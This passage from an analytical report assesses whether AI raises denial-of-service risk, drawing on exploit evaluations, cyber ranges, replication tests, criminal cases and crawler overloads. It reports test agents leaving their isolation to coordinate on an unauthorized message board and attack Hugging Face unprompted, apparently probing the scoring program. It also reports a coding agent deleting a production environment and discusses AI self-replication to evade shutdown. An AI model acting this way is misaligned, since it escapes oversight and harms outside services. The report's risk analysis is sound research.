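Mythos Preview caused slightly more than twice as many of the simpler crashes, and it also took full control of some programs, which the older models had not done. Those models could already crash a lot of software, so the advance matters more for building botnets than for crash attacks. These totals also overstate the number of possible outages, because an attacker can't reach many of these programs over the internet and an operator can set a crashed program to restart automatically.

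A test on the Firefox browser showed an even larger gap in takeover skills. The researchers asked each model to turn flaws that Mozilla had already fixed into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this skill worried them most, because Mythos Preview could also combine partial exploits into a complete attack. Halstead and Righetti had identified the same step as the main obstacle to data-damaging worms.

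Causing a crash is often easier than taking over a machine, even for Mythos Preview. The model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets one physical server host several customers' rented machines. Carlini and colleagues write that an attacker renting one could easily use the flaw to disable the whole server. Mythos Preview tried and failed to turn the flaw into a working takeover. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, crashes the program but would be hard to exploit further.

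The claim most relevant to botnets may be that Mythos Preview can write exploits for publicly known flaws that many owners haven't fixed. But most of the published examples involve operating systems and browsers that experts have examined for decades, not the cheap connected devices that attackers already infect without AI.

### How reliable the flaw-finding results are

Anthropic developed the model and wrote the account, so outside confirmation is important. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's flaw reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent. The OpenBSD flaw has better outside confirmation because the OpenBSD project has since patched it.

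Outsiders could not check most of the other findings. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published its account in April 2026, so it withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its documents. When Anthropic releases one of these documents, anyone can match it to its fingerprint to prove that Anthropic had it in April, but other experts will still have to judge how serious the flaw is.

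The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, independently tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two figures for Mythos Preview may come from different sets of tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that XBOW, a security company, confirmed Mythos Preview's strength in analyzing source code.

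Mythos Preview had advantages in Anthropic's tests that an attacker often lacks. It could read the program's source code and crash a private copy repeatedly without alerting anyone. An attacker may not know which version of a program a hospital runs, and the first failed attempt on the live service could reveal the attack.

The search also focused on memory errors, partly because software tools can confirm them reliably. An input that makes a program slow is harder to classify, because someone has to decide how slow is too slow. Anthropic's results are therefore weak evidence about overload flaws, such as one that lets a search request use far more computation than the programmers expected.

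### Breaking into simulated networks

Controlling a botnet or disabling a protected system may take many steps, so AISI also tests models on whole intrusions. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models can attack safely. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside.

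In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports newer results from May, including the first completion of Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI then built harder ranges and published results for one, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

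| Range | Model | Result published | Completed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
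| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small improvements. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent, and with 6 it could be from 26 to 88 percent, so the rise between April and May could be chance. Digital Watch reports that an earlier AISI publication recorded 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, a difference that could also easily be chance. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy is much too large to be chance.

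Zero Energy was also a more realistic test. AISI built it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses. The network has three separate parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run.

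Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than planned, although they still had no login credentials. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team watched the network or responded, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

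AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could improve performance. Both assessments are reasonable, since the test made the network easier to attack but also limited the attacker. The NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But it warns against concluding that they can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team.

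### What network intrusions would add to denial of service

An attacker with administrative control of a company's systems could switch them off without flooding them with traffic. This is the most direct way the skills tested on Zero Energy could make a service unavailable. Traffic filters and extra bandwidth would not prevent it, so a hospital or payment company would need to detect and remove the intruder.

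Breaking into companies one at a time is an expensive way to collect bandwidth for floods. An attacker who wanted 1 terabit per second would need to compromise 1,000 companies with 1-gigabit connections. At $168 per company, model use alone would cost $168,000, even if every company were as easy to break into as Zero Energy. Botnet operators get similar capacity from about 100,000 televisions with 10 megabits per second each, and simple malicious programs can infect those automatically.

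Live defenders also affect floods and intrusions differently. An intruder usually has to stay hidden until the work is done, and none of AISI's ranges had people looking for intruders. A flood is obvious once it begins, so the attacker instead has to keep enough machines running while defenders filter their traffic and internet providers cut them off, which AISI's ranges don't test.

### Working for hours and judging success

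La Poste's outage lasted for days, and an attacker who wants a similar effect has to keep responding to defenders. Tests of long tasks are indirect evidence of whether an AI agent could do this alone. AISI estimates how long a cyber task, in human working time, a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

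Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without this limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth task every time. The tasks are now too easy to show where these models start to fail.

A long capture-the-flag task differs from a long denial-of-service attack because it ends once the model retrieves the hidden text, and the network usually stays the same while the model works. A denial-of-service attacker has to keep the service down while engineers add filters and change the network. No published test settles whether an agent that can solve a difficult puzzle in eight hours could also keep a website offline for that long.

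An agent also needs a way to check whether its attack is working. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) studies agents attacking a simulated network without an active defender. One component plans, another runs the commands, and a third compares the output with the criteria for success and decides whether to continue, retry or stop. According to the paper, a result the third component accepts may not have been independently verified. An outage would be harder to verify than most steps in these attacks, because a website that stops responding to the agent may only be blocking it.

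### Acquiring computers and copying itself

An AI system that could obtain computers and copy itself onto them would be harder to shut down and might use them to send attack traffic. AISI has tested models on simplified versions of the tasks involved. Their success rate rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025.

RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI released in 2025, divides replication into obtaining resources such as money and computers, getting a copy of the model's files out, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. In the original experiments, models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably.

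An AI system can have a high success rate on separate tasks and still have a low one for the whole process. If an attempt needed four steps and each had a 60 percent chance of success, all four would succeed about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). An agent that could try each step twice would raise this to about 50 percent. It could lose its second try if a bank or cloud company noticed the first failure and closed the account, so tests without live defenders may exaggerate success.

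AISI cautioned that replication was unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behavior. These findings predate Mythos Preview and the Astra models, so its caution may no longer apply to the strongest systems.

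Replication is also a different skill from building a botnet. A television can't run a copy of a large language model, but an agent can control one remotely. An AI system could fail every replication test and still operate a large botnet from one computer. If it did replicate, it would probably gain fewer machines than a botnet has, but ones with faster connections.

### Helping less skilled people

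The best experiment on uplift is a randomized trial that AISI commissioned from the research organization RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave the other half no access to AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted three multi-step simulated attacks. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

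AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the results for those attacks could not show a small benefit.

The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect on novices. If half the participants were novices, about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not. When about half of each group succeeds, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is

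1.96 × √(0.25/39 + 0.25/39) ≈ 0.22

An 18-point benefit would fall within this 22-point margin, so the result is compatible both with no benefit and with one that would matter a great deal if many people tried to attack services.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not statistically significant either. Comparing only people who finished can understate AI's benefit. If some weaker participants finished only because they had AI, and did so slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed.

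AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. This could lead more people to try to build a botnet, even if most still fail.

The models' safeguards also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI access encountered refusals, and a fifth of the AI group had to follow up at least three times. The trial is therefore more realistic about safeguards than AISI's tests of Zero Energy, but it is weaker evidence of what someone could do with an unrestricted model.

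RAND's trial ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an attacker take over a system, and had a working exploit the next morning. This suggests newer models can do much of the work themselves rather than just advise a person. But Anthropic's engineers are not typical novices, and the anecdote includes no comparison group or failure rate. Repeating the trial with a 2026 model would provide better evidence.

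Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and open-source developers, but the public could get similar capabilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC now cites a gap of 4 to 6 months and expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

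### AI on the defending side

The same skill in finding flaws can help programmers repair them before an attack. In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA announced the winners of a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77 percent, compared with 37 percent in the previous year's semifinal. They patched 43 of the 54, at $152 per fix, and also found 18 previously unknown flaws.

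These results concern software flaws in general. A similar system could probably repair some overload flaws, for example by limiting how long a program works on one request. But it would have to choose a limit that stops abuse without rejecting legitimate requests that need a lot of work. A crash is easier to fix, because the programmer can check that the input no longer crashes the program and that normal functions still work.

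AI systems may already find flaws faster than developers can fix them. When Anthropic published its account, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic has people check the most serious reports before sending them to developers, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much of this software. AI could help by writing patches, but someone still has to review each patch, and the owners of the machines have to install it.

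Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though attackers may benefit first. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but developers now routinely use them to find flaws before attackers do. The comparison works best for software that developers actively maintain and users update, and many devices in botnets don't run such software.

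The NCSC advises organizations to install patches within hours rather than days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they can't patch or monitor. A hospital with technical staff can try to follow this advice, but most owners of infected televisions won't. AI-written patches will therefore probably do more to prevent crashes at well-run services than to shrink the botnets that flood them.

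## AI in recorded attacks and accidental overloads

Real incidents involve live defenders and working services, which laboratory tests leave out. Criminals have used AI agents to run a small botnet and to break into organizations. Programs that collect data for AI companies have also overloaded websites by accident. But there appears to be no public account of an outage caused by a denial-of-service attack that an AI system planned and carried out.

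This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a victim can see where attack traffic comes from but not whether a chatbot helped someone plan the attack. AI's role usually becomes known only if investigators obtain the attacker's records or an AI developer examines its own.

### Chatbots on booter websites

The most widely repeated claim about AI and denial of service comes from Netscout, which sells protection against such attacks. Its security technology chief, Darren Anstee, told Verdict that booters now have chatbots. He said a customer only has to tell the chatbot which organization to attack and when, and it studies the victim, chooses the best attacks and launches them.

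The original evidence is much weaker. Hummel, in *When Chatbots Become Attack Coordinators*, a post on Netscout's website, identifies one AI assistant on one booter. He describes what such an assistant "would" and "could" do, but gives no conversation records, user numbers or attacks traced to it. He also urges companies to prepare "even before confirmed AI integrations emerge", which seems to conflict with his statement that one already exists. ITPro's *Think DDoS attacks are bad now?* describes the assistant's ability to study victims as hypothetical.

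Netscout later used firmer wording without stronger evidence. *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026), its report on the second half of 2025, calls the use of AI in these attacks an "operational reality". The report's only example of a booter with a chatbot is the same one as before, and it now lists what that chatbot "can" do. A Netscout engineer quoted by ITWeb also linked AI to record-breaking attacks and cited the Aisuru botnet, but Aisuru's capacity came from its infected devices.

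Netscout's attack counts provide little support either. The company recorded about 8 million attacks in each half of 2025 and called the number relatively stable. In *DDoS-for-Hire and the Evolving Use of AI*, another post on the company's website, Conrad argues instead that attacks are growing so consistently that easier tools must be attracting more attackers. He concedes that no single measure "can be attributed solely to AI adoption".

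The number of attacks rose to 9.1 million in the first half of 2026. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) calls this an increase of nearly a quarter over a year. That would mean about 7.4 million attacks in the first half of 2025, rather than the 8 million Conrad gives. The number of very large attacks grew much faster, and Help Net Security attributes much of that growth to the operators of Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and their successors.

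The share of attacks using a single method rose from 48.76 percent in the second half of 2025 to 52.27 percent in the first half of 2026. Netscout says chatbots help attackers combine several methods, so this share should have fallen if chatbots were planning many attacks. The chatbots may still be effective, because few customers may have access to one and a single method is often enough.

Netscout also cites a 219 percent increase in mentions of malicious AI tools on underground channels. Conrad attributes the figure to a 2025 report by the security company KELA, which appears to compare 2024 with 2023. If so, the increase happened before the period Netscout was describing. Mentions also include advertisements, which can be misleading. Conrad notes that Trend Micro reviewed one AI product sold to criminals and found that some of the advertised features were missing.

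Conrad's most concrete example is about building botnets rather than launching attacks. In January 2025, someone on a criminal forum advertised a program that finds devices with a known flaw, recommended it for botnets and said that ChatGPT had helped improve it. This is plausible because chatbots are good at improving code, but the claim comes from the advertiser. Conrad does not connect the program to any botnet.

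Netscout's next report, *Attacks on Demand*, covers the first half of 2026 and gives AI less prominence. None of its five key findings concerns AI. The booters that Netscout reviewed had control panels with preset options, according to Help Net Security, so a chatbot would save their customers little effort.

A chatbot that did make attacks more effective could spread quickly from one booter to others. Netscout found nearly identical technology behind competing booters, which suggests that a few operators supply many of them. Police who seize a booter with a chatbot could check the booter's records to see how many customers used the chatbot and whether their attacks differed from other customers'.

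### What AI developers' misuse reports can reveal

Unlike traffic-filtering companies, AI developers can examine what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases fall into seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. Denial of service is not a separate area, so any such case would count as a cyber operation. The Next Web says that AI made attacks cheaper in the cyber cases but did not create new kinds. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also emphasizes how attackers exploit software flaws and get into victims' systems.

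Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques that includes denial of service. It concluded that attackers are using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This matters more for intrusions than for ordinary floods, which have few complex stages once the attacker controls a botnet.

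The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of everyone who misuses Claude. Anthropic selected banned accounts with enough detail to assess thoroughly. This probably excluded many people who asked only a question or two about overloading a website, and they are the most similar to booter customers. A developer also can't monitor a booter that runs an open-weight model on its own server, so even a complete list of banned accounts would omit some attackers.

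### A small botnet run by an AI agent

The best-documented botnet run with an AI agent consisted of eight computers at a dental clinic. TrendAI Research's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyzes 200 session logs from its operator, a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, in March and April 2026. The operator typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and the agent sent the commands and reported the results.

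The operator used the botnet to look through the clinic's files and gain access to its patient database. TrendAI Research does not describe a flood of traffic. If eight computers each sent 10 megabits per second, they would send 80 megabits per second in total, less than the 100 megabits per second that Cloudflare says can overwhelm a server or website.

The title refers to how quickly the agent moved the botnet to a new command server after security software began blocking the old connections. The operator gave the instruction at 12:42, and the new server was running by 12:48. But when the operator returned from a break at 14:20, the agent reported that no infected computers had connected. By 15:12 it had worked out that the old and new servers were splitting the traffic, and it told the operator to shut down the old one. All the computers had reconnected by 15:22.

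The move therefore took two hours and 40 minutes, including the break, and the agent had already written a guide to the old setup. The agent still saved the operator a lot of skilled work. The operator did none of the coding or debugging, and TrendAI Research estimates that an experienced developer could have written the software in a day.

TrendAI Research also reports that the AI wrote 89 percent of the text in the logs and the operator 11 percent. (It describes this as twelve times as much text, but the percentages give about eight times.) Share of text is a poor measure of who did the work, because a person can make an important decision in one sentence while an agent produces pages of routine output.

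TrendAI Research warns that police seizures will matter less if an agent can rebuild a server in minutes from a short set of instructions. In this case, though, the operator still controlled the old server and the address that the infected computers contacted. A server rebuilt after a seizure is of little use unless the infected computers can find it, and rebuilding it faster doesn't solve that problem.

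### A botnet advertised with AI features

*Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a botnet for sale that includes AI but doesn't use it to direct floods. According to research by the filtering company Qrator, the software can query xAI's Grok model, which selects from a fixed list of actions for staying hidden on an infected computer. If the model doesn't respond, the software uses preset actions.

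Such a feature could still increase the botnet's flood capacity by keeping computers infected for longer, but there is no evidence that it does. Qrator relied on the seller's advertisement, documentation, screenshots and messages, and found no test results for the advertised ability to get past protection.

One of the botnet's 18 attack methods targets companies that pay for AI services. It uses a valid access key to send paid requests to the AI provider until the victim's credit runs out. Security specialists call this denial of wallet. The victim's website stays online, but a chatbot or other feature that depends on the credit stops working. Filtering traffic to the website doesn't help because the requests go directly to the AI provider.

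A spending limit, like a cap on a website's traffic, keeps the bill down but takes an AI feature offline once the account reaches it. A low limit is sensible for a shop's chatbot, but a hospital that relied on AI to sort urgent messages would also need a backup, such as staff who could take over.

### BOSSAI: many agents and many errors

In a much larger operation, one person in Taiwan directed 12 AI agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, reports that the targets included banks, universities, military systems and government emergency services. The operator broke into universities and emergency services providers and stole medical and personal data.

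BOSSAI was an intrusion campaign, not a denial-of-service attack. Stealing data requires less control than shutting systems down, so the confirmed thefts don't show that the operator could have caused an outage. Acronis presumes the motive was money.

Some agents built and maintained the operation's infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked, though these roles sometimes overlapped. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit flaws. The operator therefore ran modified models on local computers. These models did not refuse, but they were less capable and had limited computing power.

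Those models often made mistakes, invented information and produced more data than one person could handle. Because the operator had told the agents to work without asking questions, they skipped some potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base that they classified as outside their assignment.

This supports the forecast that agents can help one person investigate many potential victims. It also suggests that successful attacks may increase much less than targets do, because the operator has to check the agents' work. Suppose the agents produce 500 promising findings a day, 450 of them are wrong, and each takes five minutes to check. The operator would need almost 42 hours to check them all. Better models would make fewer errors and require less checking, so BOSSAI is weak evidence about what the same person could do with a leading model that did not refuse.

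### Agents that attacked without orders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report and a separate investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, appeared in August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

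METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is evidence that agents can choose an outside target and work together against it. But these agents were already doing hacking tasks, so it is less clear how often agents would attack a service while doing ordinary office work.

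The agents broke into the site to get information rather than flooding it with traffic, and an outage would have hindered them. Even if all 700 had sent 10 web requests per second, the total of 7,000 per second would have been less than 1 percent of Cloudflare's threshold for a hyper-volumetric attack. That could still overwhelm a small website, especially if each request took a lot of work to process. The main concern for denial of service is that the agents coordinated on this scale without a person directing them.

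Agents have also interrupted services by mistake. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. This caused a 13-hour outage of a tool that customers use to track their costs. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions rather than the AI. The agent had permission to change the system, so it could cause the outage without a flood of traffic.

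### Crawlers that overload websites

The best-documented overloads connected with AI are accidental and come from crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. Search engines have used crawlers for decades, and AI companies use them to collect training data and to find current information for users' questions. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should avoid, but compliance is voluntary.

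Website operators have published some figures on the effects.

| Website | Load that the operator reported | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia (Wikipedia and related sites) | Bandwidth for images and videos rose 50 percent from January 2024 to early 2025 | Less spare capacity for surges in readers |
| Read the Docs (software manuals) | One crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 | More than $5,000 in bandwidth charges |
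| GNOME (open-source software) | 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, 97 percent of which failed a proof-of-work check | Visitors had to pass the check before using the site |
| SourceHut (software hosting) | No total given | Dozens of brief outages a week |

Crawlers can use more server resources than readers even if they fetch fewer pages. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers, but crawlers also collect obscure pages, which must come from its central servers. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots made about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most resource-intensive traffic. Bots therefore generated about 3.4 times as much of this traffic per page view as people did. These figures include all bots, not just those working for AI companies.

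Crawler traffic can also leave a site short of capacity when people need it. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video, hosted by Wikimedia, of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Some of Wikimedia's network connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. People caused the surge, but Wikimedia found that bots had already raised the normal level of traffic, which left less capacity to handle it.

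Some crawlers generate as much traffic as an attack. One downloaded 73 terabytes from Read the Docs in a month, an average of about 220 megabits per second. On its busiest day it downloaded nearly 10 terabytes, averaging more than 900 megabits per second. Most network-layer attacks are smaller than that and end within ten minutes. The comparison isn't exact, because the crawler used the site's outgoing bandwidth, while a flood fills its incoming connection. Read the Docs still had to pay for the bandwidth.

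GNOME's example involved much less traffic, with 81,000 requests averaging only nine per second. But the site hosts software projects with long histories, and comparing old versions of a program can take the server far more work than loading an ordinary page. Application-layer attacks exploit this same weakness, and a crawler can encounter it just by following every link.

Similar problems affect libraries and research archives. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, more than 90 percent of 66 respondents said aggressive bots were visiting their archives, usually more than once a week. Many reported slow service or outages. Archives with problems were probably more likely to respond, so the share among all archives may be lower.

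Website operators often can't tell who is responsible for automated traffic. Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute in which Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of evading blocks by changing addresses and disguising its crawlers. When a crawler isn't honestly labeled, operators can't ask its owner to slow it down, and they may blame an AI company for someone else's program. Industry totals don't identify who is responsible either. *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a finding by Akamai, which sells protection against bots, that AI helped increase bot traffic by 300 percent in 2025, mainly on commercial sites. The figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI or how many sites became unavailable.

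Some remedies are easier when an overload is accidental. A company that wants data from a website needs the site to stay online, so it has a reason to fetch pages more slowly or accept a bulk copy of the data. But it may not notice the damage if each of its many crawlers sends only a few requests.

### A flaw in ChatGPT's crawler

An attacker can also misuse an AI company's crawler. In January 2025, the security researcher Benjamin Flesch published an advisory about a part of ChatGPT that visited web links supplied in a request. This part did not limit the number of links or check whether they all led to the same website. One request to OpenAI could therefore cause many requests to a victim's website, and Flesch reported rates of 20 to 5,000 per second.

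This was a form of amplification, but it did not require a false sender address. The victim would have received the traffic from cloud servers running OpenAI's crawler rather than from the attacker. Five thousand requests per second is far below the record rates but could overload a small website.

Flesch demonstrated a flaw but did not report an attack on a real victim. OpenAI reportedly disabled the function after he published the advisory. The flaw did not depend on the language model's abilities, and programmers could prevent it by removing duplicate links and limiting how quickly the crawler visits any one site. Such limits are also important for AI agents that open web pages for users, since many people may send agents to one site at once.

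### What developers' safeguards have stopped

AI developers try to prevent deliberate misuse by forbidding attacks in their usage rules, training models to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. They may also give their most capable models only to customers they have vetted.

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits developing denial-of-service tools and managing botnets. Attackers can ignore the policy, but it gives the company grounds to close their accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators look into suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts involved. After studying 832 banned accounts, Anthropic also updated the automated classifiers it uses to look for dangerous users. A ban only delays an attacker who can open another account or switch to a different company's model.

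The criminal cases provide some evidence that refusals work. In BOSSAI, refusals pushed the operator toward models that made more mistakes. In the dental-clinic case, Gemini refused to build a program that would spread by itself and infect as many computers as possible. That request was the most relevant to denial of service, because eight computers are of little use for a flood and a self-spreading program might have added many more. According to the logs, the operator moved to other tasks after failing to get around a refusal.

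Refusals did much less to prevent routine technical work. Gemini set up and repaired the command server, and commercial models helped build BOSSAI's infrastructure. Ordinary companies also need servers and programs that control computers remotely, so a model often can't recognize a criminal project from one step. Requests to send heavy traffic to a website are similarly ambiguous, because a company may be testing its own site before a ticket sale. An AI service could better decide whether to help if it could verify who owns the website.

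Monitoring should be able to catch more than refusals, because investigators can look at many sessions together. But the Gemini logs cover more than a month, so any monitoring was too slow to prevent a long series of crimes. Closing the account sooner would have seriously set back the operator, who relied on the agent for all the coding. Closing an account would do less against a botnet like x47.c, whose advertised software keeps working without the AI model.

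The effectiveness of vetted access is harder to judge. The Next Web reports that only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. That case was distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers. Tighter access and stronger safeguards may have prevented other misuse, but those models were available for only part of the period, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

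Rules for customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and no customer had asked for the attack. To prevent such attacks, a developer has to limit what agents can reach during a test and stop them when they leave the assigned network. The agents' unauthorized message board also shows why developers need to check that the isolation works, particularly when hundreds of agents run at once.
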